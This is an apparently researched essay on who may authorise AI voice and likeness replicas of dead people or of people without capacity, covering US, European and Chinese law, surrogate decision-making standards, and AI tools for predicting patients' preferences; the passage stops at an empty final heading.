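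The father was a private man whose name had no commercial value, so this act does not protect him. If he had been a singer, who decides would depend on his will. A clause leaving "everything else" to his daughter would give her the right, even if he had never thought about replicas. Without a will or any other transfer, his widow would own half the right and his two children a quarter each. The act requires agreement from the owners of more than half, so the widow would need the agreement of at least one child, and the children could not go ahead without her. Those who agree exercise the right "for the benefit of all of those persons", meaning all the relatives who own it. If the singer had not transferred the right and had no surviving spouse, child, grandchild or parent, the right would end, and nobody could refuse on his behalf.

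Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act covers the father because it protects every individual "living or dead", according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Redline Elvis Act* (2024). It bans knowingly making someone's voice or likeness available to the public without authority. It also applies to a company that offers software mainly for producing a particular person's voice or image, if the company knows that nobody authorised it. As an heir, the daughter could probably authorise a voice clone under the act. She would not need permission under the act for a chatbot that only writes text, because it uses neither his voice nor his image.

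Tennessee's right of publicity lasts for ten years after death. After that, it ends if the heirs make no commercial use of the person's identity for two years. A song still on sale counts as use. According to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Tennessee*, the right may last indefinitely if heirs keep exploiting it. This suits the owners of Elvis's likeness, but a family that wants to leave an ordinary man in peace loses the right because it sells nothing that uses his identity.

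New York changed its law on replicas of dead performers on 11 December 2025, when Governor Hochul signed the amendments, the law firm MSK reports. The old version penalised the use of a replica only if the public was likely to think that the rights holders had approved it, and a clear disclaimer in the credits was enough to avoid liability. New York State Senate's *S. 8391* (2025) removed the disclaimer exemption and extended the rule from scripted works and live music to audiovisual works and sound recordings in general. To be liable, the user must know that the replica is unauthorised. The bill also narrowed the definition of a performer by adding a requirement that the person's name, voice or likeness had commercial value, so a dancer who spent her whole career in the chorus may have lost protection.

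Congress has considered a national rule but has not enacted one. Senators introduced the current version of the NO FAKES Act in May 2026, and Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously on 18 June. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

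The *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. Senate, sets stricter limits on licences granted by the living than on those granted after death. A living person's licence can last no more than ten years and must describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms. A licence granted after death requires only a written agreement signed by the rights holder. This seems the wrong way round, because a living singer who dislikes what a studio does with her voice can complain and refuse to renew, while a dead singer depends entirely on what the heir signed.

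Denmark has taken a different approach, with a plan to add protection against realistic imitations to its copyright law. According to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), the law would require consent from the person imitated, and protection would last for 50 years after death. Satire and parody would generally be exempt. The plan was still a proposal in June 2026, with a start date of 1 July, according to IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU advice service. The paragraphs on performers in AEPO-ARTIS's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), an unofficial translation, require the performer's own consent and set the 50-year term, but they don't name anyone who can consent after the performer dies. Cyprus has already enacted a shorter version that closely follows the Danish bill. Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* reports that it passed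 without public consultation or parliamentary debate.

China has a growing trade in replicas of the dead, and in April 2026 its internet regulator published draft rules on "digital virtual humans". Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures* explains that providers would need separate consent before using sensitive personal information to model someone, and would have to delete the information if the person withdrew consent. Roya News' *China moves to tighten controls as “digital deceased avatars” industry surges* describes a ban on making replicas of people without their consent. The dead can neither give nor withdraw consent, so their families have to rely on the Civil Code. It lets a spouse, child or parent sue over misuse of a dead person's name, likeness, reputation or privacy, and other close relatives can sue if none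 of those survive. This right to sue does not make the relatives owners of the likeness. Separate rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

None of the American texts imposes a general duty to decide as the dead person would have. People who want to bind their heirs must put the right in a trust with conditions, as Robin Williams did, or sign a contract.

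### The ordinary dead

Most people have no commercially valuable identity and no lawyer considering how their voice might be used. The legal scholar Victoria Haneman wrote *The Law of Digital Resurrection* (2025) with them in mind. According to Peacock's summary in *When the Dead Text Back*, the right to privacy ends at death, and trademark law may help celebrities but not the average person. Wills do not fill the gap, because most Americans die without one. Lower-income people, women, and Black and multiracial Americans are less likely to have one, so a platform's terms of service more often determine what happens to their data.

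Haneman treats replicas made for advertising separately from those made for mourning. For mourning replicas, she would regulate access to the dead person's data instead of judging each replica. Her main proposal is a right to have that data deleted, which a fiduciary could exercise for the dead person within twelve months. The fiduciary would not have to prove that a particular chatbot was insulting or false, and the company could not build one from deleted accounts. Peacock adds that such a right would push platforms to plan for dead users' accounts.

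The proposal would work well against strangers and data brokers. It would do less in the daughter's case, because the messages she wants to use are already on her phone. If she is the executor, she would also decide whether to delete the rest. Twelve months is also a short time for a grieving family to make a choice it cannot undo. A person who wants everything deleted would do better to say so in advance and name someone who is unlikely to want to use the data to carry out the deletion.

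### Who objected, and in what role

Publicly known cases show how poorly the legal categories fit the people involved. Joshua Barbeau used Project December to talk to a simulation of his dead fiancée, which he made from samples of her old messages and a short description he wrote. He was not her executor. California's statute does not include fiancés in its list of relatives, so any right would have gone to her parents unless she had left it to him. But the statute does not cover private text chatbots, so he did not need the right. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a survivor's relationship may justify access to the source material without establishing broad authority to speak for the dead. Barbeau could fairly reread her messages, but he had much weaker grounds for deciding what a simulation of her would say, even though almost no one else would hear it.

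The parents of the singer Qiao Renliang objected to videos that fans had made of him after his death. A celebrity's voice and face are easy to find, which made the videos possible, but as Shi and DiFranzo observe, public availability doesn't settle whether a use is authorised. The parents' objection would have been strong even if they had owned no rights to his voice or face, because the fans were showing strangers a talking version of their dead son. China's Civil Code gives parents in this position standing to sue. But being entitled to object doesn't mean they would have been equally justified in selling a talking version of him themselves.

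In January 2024 the comedy podcast Dudesy released an hour-long special in the voice of George Carlin, who had died in 2008. The makers first presented it as the work of an AI system that had studied his routines. After Carlin's estate sued, a spokeswoman said that one of the hosts had written the script. In a settlement that April, the makers agreed to take the special down and not to use Carlin's voice or likeness again without the estate's approval.

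No court ruled on the claims, so the settlement is not a precedent. California had not yet passed AB 1836, which would give the estate a clearer claim that cloning Carlin's voice requires its consent, though the makers could argue that a comedy special about current events is satire. Through the settlement, the estate used its right to stop strangers from attracting an audience with Carlin's name. If the estate later approved another special, the new jokes would be lawful, but Carlin would not have written them.

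Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate established its right to stop others from using his likeness long before AI replicas existed. In 1982, in a case about a company that sold plastic busts of King, the Supreme Court of Georgia held that the right of publicity survives death. In October 2025, users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, made disrespectful videos of him. OpenAI paused depictions of King at the estate's request. In a joint statement with the estate, it announced that representatives or estates of public figures could ask it not to allow those figures' likenesses in Sora.

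This was quicker than a lawsuit and did not depend on which state's law applied. But it was an opt-out, so users could make videos of a dead public figure until someone with authority noticed and complained. The King estate is well organised and used to defending its rights, but a minor politician who died in 1970 may have no estate left to send the request.

Dolly Parton's death in 2026 raised the same issues. The Irish Times' *Dolly Parton was exploring an avatar show* (2026) reports that she had been looking into an avatar show before she died and called what technology can do "just crazy". In September her sister Stella criticised the "AI and endless garbage" that people were sharing, according to Euronews' *Dolly Parton’s sister criticises 'AI and endless garbage'* (2026) and Patton's *Dolly Parton's Sister Says 'Fake AI Garbage' Has Been Challenging to Ignore* (2026). Her complaint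 was about what the public was posting, not about a decision by the estate.

Parton's interest in an avatar show suggests that she did not object to the idea, and it would help an estate that wanted to stage one. It is not consent to a particular show, let alone to a chatbot that gives fans advice in her voice. Stella Parton's distress is a good reason for people to stop posting fakes, but under Tennessee's act she could refuse permission only as an executor, an heir or someone named in the will.

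### When the heir is paid

Suppose the father was a local radio presenter with a loyal audience. A company offers $40,000 to license his voice for a replica that will host a new programme. The daughter is his executor, and she and her brother are equal heirs, so her share is $20,000. She wants to do what he would have wanted, but she is not sure what that was.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to consent on behalf of a dead man's estate. Let p be her honest estimate of the chance that he would have agreed, and let F be her share of the fee. She cares about getting the decision right, so she feels a yes as a gain of w if he would have agreed and a loss of w if he would have refused. If saying no is worth zero to her, saying yes is worth pw − (1 − p)w + F, which is positive when p is greater than 1/2 − F/(2w).

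Without a fee, she says yes only if she thinks he would probably have agreed. If w is $50,000, her $20,000 share lowers the threshold from 50% to 30%. She could then license his voice while believing that he would probably have refused, even though she cares about his wishes more than twice as much as about the money. If her share rose above $50,000, she would say yes whatever she believed. The real effect may be worse, because the prospect of a fee can also change p. People who want a particular answer tend to remember the evidence for it, such as the time he joked about living forever.

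In Maine, the ban on self-dealing binds executors as well as trustees, but in its current form it would change little here. It protects the beneficiaries, who are the daughter and her brother. The brother also receives $20,000, and if he agrees to the deal, it will normally stand. The rule does not help the father because, legally, the estate exists for the heirs, and earning money for them is part of the executor's job.

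The rule would help him if the law treated the daughter as holding the power to authorise a replica on her father's behalf. Her fee would then be a conflict of interest, and he could not consent to it now that he is dead. Under two of Maine's usual exceptions, she could still decide and keep the fee if he had authorised the payment in advance or a court approved it. Otherwise she would have to give up her share or let someone who earns nothing from the licence decide. In either case F is zero for the person deciding, and the threshold returns to 50%. If she decided herself, her wish to hear his voice again would still influence her, which is a reason to prefer an outsider when the evidence is close.

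A fair objection to so strict a rule is that many people would be glad for their voice to support their family, and a widow who relied on her husband's earnings may need the money more than he needed his voice to go unused. A husband who wants this can say so in writing, and the rule would then let her be paid. If he wrote nothing, his concern for her is evidence that he would have agreed, and someone without a share in the fee can take it into account.

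Laws that take away heirs' right to a likeness unless they use it would work against such a rule. Under the NO FAKES bill as introduced, heirs can renew their right after ten years only if they show authorised public use of the voice or likeness during the previous two years. A proxy who refused every offer because the father would have hated them would lose the right, and with it the power to refuse later offers. Legislators could avoid this by letting heirs renew the right with a sworn statement that they are keeping it to refuse offers.

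## What a surrogate can permit for a living person without capacity

A surrogate who licenses a living person's voice can frighten that person with it, which cannot happen when an heir licenses the voice of someone who has died. Suppose Ruth, a retired teacher, signed up with a replica company at 68 and recorded hours of stories so that her grandchildren could talk to a version of her after her death. At 74 she has Alzheimer's disease. When her son Daniel tries the replica during a visit, she asks who else is in the room and why that woman is using her name. The contract is due for renewal, and the company wants Daniel to consent because Ruth no longer can.

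### Who decides

Daniel should first find out whether Ruth can decide for herself. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presumes that she can. She lacks capacity for a particular decision only if an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. Retaining it briefly may be enough. Nobody can treat her as unable to decide until all practicable help has failed. Because capacity is specific to each decision, she may be unable to follow a data licence but still able to decide whether she wants that machine switched on in her sitting room.

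If a person cannot decide for herself, the surrogate she chose comes first. In England and Wales, she may have signed a lasting power of attorney, a registered document that can cover her welfare, her property or both. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an attorney cannot appoint a successor. If she appointed nobody, the Court of Protection can make the decision itself or appoint a deputy. The court should prefer to make the decision itself, and should keep any deputy's powers as narrow and brief as practicable. Many American states instead have a statutory list of relatives who may make medical decisions.

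English law gives next of kin no such general power. People who look after Ruth have legal protection for acts of care or treatment that they reasonably believe are in her best interests. That protection covers helping her dress but is unlikely to cover licensing her voice. Even an attorney's position is unclear, because the Act mentions neither voice nor likeness, and Daniel may hold power over her property but not her welfare. A property attorney can make only modest gifts, such as birthday presents and donations to charities she might have supported. If Daniel let the company keep valuable recordings that belong to Ruth for free, he might be exceeding his power to make gifts.

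### How courts built the order of standards

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) gives two reasons why the orthodox order puts known wishes ahead of substituted judgment and best interests. The first is that Ruth's own decision is better evidence of her wishes than anything inferred about her. The second, which the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued, is that a person who signs a directive exercises control over her life as well as providing evidence. Even an accurate prediction of her wishes would not give her that control.

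American courts developed these standards in cases about life support, and the U.S. Supreme Court summarized those cases in *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990). In 1976 New Jersey's highest court heard the case of Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a persistent vegetative state whose father wanted to disconnect her respirator. It held that her right to privacy included refusing treatment. The court reasoned that since she could not use that right herself, the only practical way to preserve it was to let her guardian and family decide whether she would have used it.

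Nancy Cruzan's parents faced a stricter rule. A car accident in 1983 had left her in the same condition, and they asked a Missouri hospital to stop feeding her through a tube. A trial judge agreed, partly because Nancy, at 25, had told a housemate that she would not want to go on living unless she could live "at least halfway normally". Missouri's Supreme Court thought this remark unreliable and demanded clear and convincing evidence of her wishes. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution allows states to demand such proof and does not require them to accept the judgment of close relatives without it. The LSU Law Center's *The U.S. Supreme Court’s Ruling* compares this to the rule against oral testimony about wills, which courts adopted because disputes over what the dead wanted invited fraud and family conflict.

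New Jersey had already adopted a middle position in the *Conroy* case of 1985. A surrogate could refuse treatment if there was clear evidence that the patient would have refused it. If there was only some trustworthy evidence, the burdens of continued life also had to markedly outweigh its satisfactions. If there was none, the patient's suffering had to be so bad that treatment would be inhumane. This sliding scale would suit replicas too. The replica should have to benefit Ruth herself more when Daniel has less evidence of what she wanted.

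The Supreme Court also held that Missouri could place the risk of error on those who wanted to stop treatment, because a mistaken decision to continue might be corrected later, while a mistaken decision to stop could not. The same reasoning favors waiting before making most replicas, but it favors recording someone's voice if illness is about to take it away, since nobody can record it afterwards.

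Section 4 of the English Act combines the standards. Every decision must be in the person's best interests, but the surrogate must consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything they wrote while they had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced them. The surrogate must also encourage the person to take part and, where practicable, consult their carers and anyone they named. Daniel must therefore weigh both Ruth's contract and her present fear, and section 4 does not rank them. An earlier decision is binding in itself only if it is a valid refusal of a specified medical treatment, so Daniel may depart from the contract.

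### Decisions that no surrogate may make

Under the Act, nobody may vote on another person's behalf or consent for them to marriage, a civil partnership, sex, certain steps in divorce and adoption, or anything that needs consent under the fertility statutes, such as the use of their eggs or sperm. The Act also excludes some psychiatric treatment, but only because the Mental Health Act has separate rules for it.

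Criminal law backs the ban on proxy marriage. *A Local Authority v AC & Ors (Consent to Marriage)*, a 2026 Court of Protection case, describes how officers stopped a family at the airport after an anonymous report about the validity of a woman's marriage. Three people were later charged. The law firm Irwin Mitchell's note on the case, *A Local Authority v AC (Consent to Marriage) 2026*, quotes the rule that if the victim lacks capacity, any conduct meant to bring about the marriage can be an offence, even without threats or coercion. Relatives who arrange such a marriage therefore cannot rely on good intentions as a defence.

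Parliament wrote the list in 2005, and it does not include emulation. One could argue that a surrogate may make any unlisted decision in the person's best interests. Surrogates already make very personal decisions, including whether someone has major surgery. But surgery works whether or not the patient has a view about it, while a wedding does not make a marriage unless both spouses agree, and a ballot that a surrogate fills in expresses the surrogate's opinion.

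A replica resembles both surgery and voting. The company does something to Ruth when it records her and models her voice, and a surrogate can weigh the benefits and burdens as with an operation. But if the replica tells her grandson that she approves of his girlfriend, neither Daniel nor an heir can make that her opinion, just as Daniel cannot cast her vote. If Ruth agreed to the replica saying new things while she was able to, the authority comes from her, and Daniel can only carry out what she agreed to. On his own authority, a surrogate should be able to permit a tool that conveys a person's own words, but not a system that answers for the person.

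### What research rules allow

Medical researchers sometimes need to study people who cannot consent, partly for the benefit of others. If a study would need the consent of a person with capacity, the Act allows researchers to include someone without capacity only if an approved body has accepted the project. (Clinical trials of medicines have their own rules.) The research must concern the person's impairing condition or its treatment, and there must be reasonable grounds to believe that studying only people who can consent would be less effective. The study must either offer the person a possible benefit that justifies the burden, or aim at knowledge about the condition or the care of people who have it. If it offers only knowledge, the risk must be negligible and it must not significantly interfere with the person's privacy or freedom of action.

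The researchers must also consult someone who cares about the person and is not paid to do so. If the consultee thinks the person would probably have declined, the researchers must leave that person out of the study. During the study, the researchers may not do anything the person appears to object to, even if the only sign is physical resistance, unless they are protecting the person from harm or pain. They must withdraw anyone who indicates in any way that they want to stop.

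A hospital might meet these conditions if it recorded dementia patients to train a model that recognises when they are in pain. A company that recorded the same patients to make a general voice assistant sound more natural would not meet them, because the work has nothing to do with dementia and the company could use volunteers who can consent.

The American Common Rule, which covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, is looser for adults. It lets a legally authorised representative consent for them. Applicable law determines who can be the representative or, where no law settles the matter, the institution's policy for ordinary care does. An ethics board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits and knowledge expected from the research, and that people with impaired capacity have extra safeguards. For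 children, the rule sets graded risk limits and generally requires the agreement of those old enough to give it. It has no equivalent provisions for adults without capacity, though a board can impose them. A company that builds a replica with its own money is usually outside the rule.

The English approach to objections would work well for replicas. Ruth would not need capacity, or even a reason, to stop something that mainly benefits other people.

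### When the old wish and the new one conflict

Philosophers have discussed conflicts like Ruth's mostly through the case of Margo, an Alzheimer's patient whom Andrew Firlik met when he was a medical student. Carter (2022) recounts in *Advance Directives* that Margo painted the same picture every day and that Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that she had once signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia.

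Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, argues that autonomy is meant to let people shape their lives around their own values, even if they judge their own welfare badly. A person with serious dementia has lost this ability, so their current wishes do not cancel the decisions they made while they had it. His example is a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions in writing. If the man is competent and pleads for blood at the last moment, doctors should give it to him, even if they are sure he will regret it tomorrow. They should refuse if he pleads for blood while temporarily deranged by an accident. He would regret the transfusion in both cases, so Dworkin concludes that the decision depends on whether he is still able to change his mind.

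The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replies that a decision made today can affect only the patient's present and future. Dworkin's answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are in how life feels, and they end when the feeling ends. Critical interests are in having what one cares about come true. A sailor, for example, has an interest in the survival of his boat, and others can serve that interest after he has forgotten the boat. Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, maintains that others should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten patients' deaths if the patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

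Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, argues against Dworkin that many dementia patients who can no longer plan still value things, and that this is enough to give them critical interests and a claim to autonomy. As Carter explains, Jaworska distinguishes valuing something from merely wanting it. People who value something think they are right to value it, tie it to their self-worth, and care about it apart from how it makes them feel. A patient with these attitudes may need help to act on them, but the attitudes can still guide her care.

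Carter suggests Dworkin could reply that we would not hold people to values they expressed under a hallucinogenic drug, and that dementia also alters the mind. But this reply assumes that authentic values fit into a coherent life story, and Carter points out that illness and bereavement disrupt the stories of people without dementia too. Carter would have surrogates follow the person's present settled dispositions. *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* also defends preferences that dementia has changed, and reports that clinical practice already favours them over older directives.

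Ruth's case is easier than Margo's because Ruth gave a permission, which can go unused without being violated, while doctors who treated Margo would violate her imagined directive refusing treatment. Dworkin could answer that Ruth made the recordings for her grandchildren, a critical interest that her illness does not erase. But she wanted them to have the replica after her death, so Daniel can serve that interest by keeping the recordings and making sure she never hears the replica again. He should not delete the recordings, because she cannot make them again.

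The case would be harder if Ruth said calmly, week after week, that nobody should pretend to be her. On Jaworska's view that may be a value, and it concerns the replica's existence, so keeping the replica out of her earshot would not be enough. On Dworkin's view her earlier decision would still stand if she could no longer direct her life. Daniel should suspend the replica for the rest of her life, because the earlier Ruth loses very little by this while her grandchildren can still visit her. He should also write down what she says for whoever has to decide after her death.

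### People who never had capacity

In 1977 the highest court of Massachusetts allowed doctors to withhold chemotherapy from Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukaemia and a profound intellectual disability. It reasoned that people without capacity have the same rights as everyone else, so judges should work out what he would have decided. But he had never made a comparable decision or expressed general views from which anyone could infer what he would have chosen. Had he been competent, he would have led a different life and might have wanted different things.

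New York's highest court implicitly rejected this approach in the 1981 *Storar* case, which concerned a 52-year-old man with bladder cancer who had been profoundly disabled for most of his life. The court thought that asking what he would want if he were competent was "unrealistic", and it would not let him bleed to death just because a relative thought that was best. The Massachusetts court had a good motive, since disabled people should not have to endure every treatment that others may refuse. But a court can spare a man chemotherapy that would terrify him by considering his best interests, without inventing an opinion for him.

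Under the best-interests standard, a surrogate has to show that a decision is in the patient's interests, so the surrogate cannot justify a replica that benefits only the company and the patient's relatives, even if it does the patient no harm. *Remaining True to Ourselves* quotes the view that privacy and dignity make no difference to the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairments. If that is right, a replica that such a patient never encounters makes his life neither worse nor better.

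Most children will be able to decide for themselves one day, so a parent might try to predict what they will want. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) examines a hypothetical AI tool for doing so. It discusses Hannah Jones, a British girl who refused a heart transplant, later accepted one, and at 18 was glad she had changed her mind. The paper points out that what adults are glad of afterwards may differ from what they would have chosen, partly because a decision can shape later preferences. For example, a girl who grows up with a replica of herself may accept it at 18 mainly because it was always there.

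Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the future adult has no authority over the child, so predictions can inform a judgment about the child's best interests but cannot support substituted judgment in the adult sense. For children who will never have capacity, they think prediction is probably inappropriate, because nobody could check it and the child will have no future autonomy to respect. They also note that many jurisdictions make people wait until 18 for some cosmetic procedures and tattoos. Making a replica of a healthy eight-year-old can likewise wait until the child is an adult.

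### The disability-rights challenge

Disability-rights advocates object to any system in which one person declares another incapable and then decides for them. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and obliges states to give them the support they need to exercise it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the treaty called on states to replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making, in which supporters explain the options and help the person express a choice, but the person remains in charge (Pope 2023, *Advance Directives*). If serious efforts do not reveal what someone wants, the committee says others should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests.

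Much of this is good practice whichever theory is right. A supporter could play Ruth two voices, ask her about them on several mornings and let her hold the switch. Some people a company would treat as unable to answer would turn out to have a clear opinion.

The committee's position is less convincing when there is little to interpret. If a man has only ever communicated comfort and distress, whoever interprets his will about voice cloning is really choosing for him, perhaps with less scrutiny than a deputy, whom the court can order to file reports. Ruth's case has the opposite problem. What she willed at 68 conflicts with what she prefers at 74, and the committee's phrase does not settle which should prevail. A supporter who wants the replica could also steer a suggestible person towards it and then call it that person's own choice. Canada and Australia accepted the treaty on the understanding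 that it permits substitute decisions in some circumstances.

Defenders of the committee can reply that relatives and institutions long used the best-interests standard to impose their own preferences, and that Article 12 requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence. This is a strong argument against a test that ignores what people want, but section 4 already includes the person's wishes and feelings in the test. A surrogate deciding about a replica can respect both concerns by treating signs of unwillingness as a refusal and by requiring that the person benefit even if they seem content.

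### What a surrogate could defend

Suppose a man with a learning disability is about to have his larynx removed because of cancer. He loves talking and hates the thought of losing his voice, but he cannot understand how a company would store and use recordings of it. His sister, who is his court-appointed welfare deputy, wants to create a voice bank so that a tablet can read out what he types in a voice like his own.

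She has a strong case. He benefits, he chooses the words, and after the operation it will be too late to record him. She must still consider whether a less intrusive option would do, such as a stock synthetic voice, which would not need his recordings. She can play him both and see which he prefers. If he wants his own voice, the contract should limit the recordings to his device, forbid the company to train other products on them, and let her have them deleted. If the tablet later began composing answers for him, she would need to reconsider the arrangement, because the tablet would no longer just be conveying his words.

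Suppose a company offers £30,000 to use the voice of a woman with advanced dementia in advertisements. Her attorney says that the money would pay for better care, and that attorneys sell people's houses for the same reason. The argument is serious, because better care would certainly benefit her, but the attorney should refuse and find another way to pay for her care. Unlike the sale of a house, the advertisements would present her as endorsing products she has never heard of, which is closer to casting her vote for her. She could not notice if the company broke its promises, and the replica might stay in use long after the money had stopped helping her. The attorney may also be her heir, and stand to inherit whatever she does not spend.

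The answer might change if she had been a voice actor who licensed her voice for years and wrote that she wanted it to keep earning money. The Court of Protection can authorise someone to carry on a person's business and perform contracts they made. Her attorney, with the court's approval if necessary, would be continuing her work on terms she had set. If she became upset at hearing herself on the radio, the attorney should still stop.

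## Testing a claim about what the person would have wanted

Proxies will often say "he would have wanted it" without a supporting document. The daughter may say it about her father, and Daniel may say it about Ruth if the company proposes something her contract does not cover. Medical researchers have tested claims like these for decades, because relatives make them every day in hospitals. Their findings suggest how far a company should trust a relative's word, and newer studies suggest how far it should trust a machine.

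### How well relatives predict

The usual test needs a patient who can still answer. A researcher describes a hypothetical situation, such as a stroke that leaves the patient unable to recognise anyone, asks whether the patient would want a certain treatment, and then asks the patient's likely surrogate to guess the patient's answer. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates guessed correctly about 68% of the time.

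Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues report in *I Wish I Knew* (2025) that surrogates frequently assumed the patient wanted what they would want themselves. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes something similar in dementia care, where surrogates' own values and assumptions about life with dementia seem to influence what they recommend. A daughter who would love to leave a chatbot of herself for her children should be careful about assuming her father felt the same way.

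The 2006 review found that surrogates were no more accurate if they had discussed treatment with the patient or if the patient had chosen them. Later research is mixed. Meier and colleagues cite several studies in which earlier discussions made no clear difference and a few in which planning activities helped. Discussion does make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know, so it may leave some of them overconfident. Perhaps discussion fails to improve accuracy because families talk in general terms, such as "no machines", while researchers ask about particular cases. A father who said "I want you to remember me" also left particular cases open.

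Meier and colleagues also ran their own test with 667 people over 50 in Switzerland whose partners had answered the same survey. Of these, 27% guessed wrong about whether their partner would want resuscitation after a cardiac arrest, and 42% guessed wrong about how much their partner cared about choosing where to die. Yet more than 80% believed they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment rather well or very well. The people who felt they knew scored about half a point higher on a three-point scale than those who didn't, so their confidence was some evidence of accuracy, though far from proof.

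In the same study, 81% of respondents correctly said whether their partner would want doctors to prolong life with little hope of regaining capacity. About 95% of the people surveyed would have refused, so a stranger who predicted refusal for everyone would have been right more often than the husbands and wives, some of whom said they had no idea. The score from always giving the most common answer is the average-answer baseline, and a proxy who claims to know a particular person should be able to beat it.

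The company should ask the daughter what her father did, rather than what she thinks he would have wanted. An opinion such as "I just know he'd have loved it" could come from her own wishes, but her brother can confirm an incident such as "He kept his mother's answering-machine tape for thirty years and played it every Christmas," and the company can consider how much it proves. The company should also question the brother separately, before the two have agreed on a story.

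### Predicting from the population or the person

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler thought that statistics might predict what a patient would want better than relatives can. Their proposal, as Funer and Hempeler describe it, starts with a large survey. Researchers would ask people about their age, religion, health, attitudes and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in various situations. They would then use a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which preferences. If 70% of devout widows over 80 said they would refuse a feeding tube, the model might give a 70% chance that a devout widow of 85 who can no longer speak would refuse one.

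Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a version that would learn from the individual. They would fine-tune a language model, or train it further, on text by or about the patient. This could include emails, social media posts, browsing and purchasing histories, past treatment decisions, answers to questionnaires, and the results of choice experiments, in which people repeatedly pick between options that trade one good against another. If little of this existed, relatives could answer questions about the patient instead.

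This predictor would also estimate how the patient wanted others to make the decision, and how strongly the patient felt. A man might have preferred one treatment but cared more about letting his wife choose. Similarly, the father might have liked the idea of a chatbot, but only if both his children agreed.

Earp and colleagues would ideally get the patient's permission to use all this material, and would otherwise rely on the surrogate's. Critics have raised many objections, which Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues replied to in April in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026).

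#### The wrong kind of reason

Suppose a survey finds that most retired engineers would welcome a replica, and someone predicts from this that the father, a retired engineer, would have agreed to one. Even if the prediction is right, he would never have given his old job as his reason. Some philosophers think that respecting a person's autonomy requires others to decide on grounds the person would have recognised. The personalised version of this kind of prediction was partly an answer to them, but critics reply that a language model doesn't understand anyone's reasons either.

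Earp and colleagues answer that a predictor only has to supply information. If a family wants to respect a grandfather's autonomy, it helps to know whether he would have wanted treatment, even if nobody can say why. The predictor could also point to evidence that people can assess, such as an old email saying he would never want to live the way a friend's father did after a stroke.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if a relevant email from the patient exists, the family should simply read it, because fine-tuning a model on it removes the date, the recipient and any sign that the patient was joking. If no such email exists, the model relies on patterns from the general population but still sounds like the patient, so the family can't tell that the answer is a guess. Marchegiani would instead use AI to search the patient's records and show the relevant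 statements word for word, with their dates and context.

Marchegiani's search tool is clearly better than a model when the evidence is direct. If the father once wrote "make a robot out of me when I'm gone", the daughter needs to see whether he wrote it to his lawyer or in reply to a cartoon. The case for search over a model is weaker when the evidence is scattered. He may never have mentioned replicas but may have refused to be filmed, asked friends not to forward his messages and disliked hearing his own voice. A search for "chatbot" would miss all of this, and a model might pick up the pattern. Someone should then find the messages behind the pattern, because other people can check those but not the model's conclusion.

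#### Curated selves

People present themselves selectively online, so a model trained on their posts may learn the image they want to project. Earp and colleagues reply that a predictor could use other sources, and that some people are more open online than face to face. They add that people also try to make a good impression when planning their care with a doctor, such as by exaggerating their devotion to family.

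In the father's case, the company would be using messages he sent to his daughter, and he may have sounded more agreeable to her than to anyone else. If he praised every gadget she showed him, he may have done so more out of affection for her than because he liked the gadgets. His messages to his brother or an old colleague would be a useful check, though using them raises questions about other people's privacy.

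#### Damage to relationships

Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that if a predictor performed well, families and doctors might feel obliged, or even be legally required, to follow it. This could make it harder for them to choose what they thought was best for the patient. Others worry that a relative who disagreed with the predictor would have to justify the disagreement at a terrible time.

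Earp and colleagues would make the tool optional unless the patient had wanted it, and would leave responsibility with people. They also see a benefit when the tool and a surrogate disagree, because the surrogate might then notice that money or their own emotional needs were influencing them. This benefit seems greater for decisions about replicas than for decisions about ventilators, because a replica is rarely urgent and an heir with a share of the fee ought to explain why she thinks a prediction of refusal is wrong.

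In another reply, they say a predictor should aim at the choice that best fits a person's values rather than the one the person would actually make. Their example is a patient whose terror of needles would have led him to refuse a drug he needed. Their approach is sensible when the refusal would defeat something the patient cared about much more, but it is risky in this setting. A company could easily describe a dead man's dislike of replicas as squeamishness and claim that his deeper values favoured one. A proxy who wants to override a likely refusal should have to show which of the person's commitments the refusal would have defeated.

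### What the tests found

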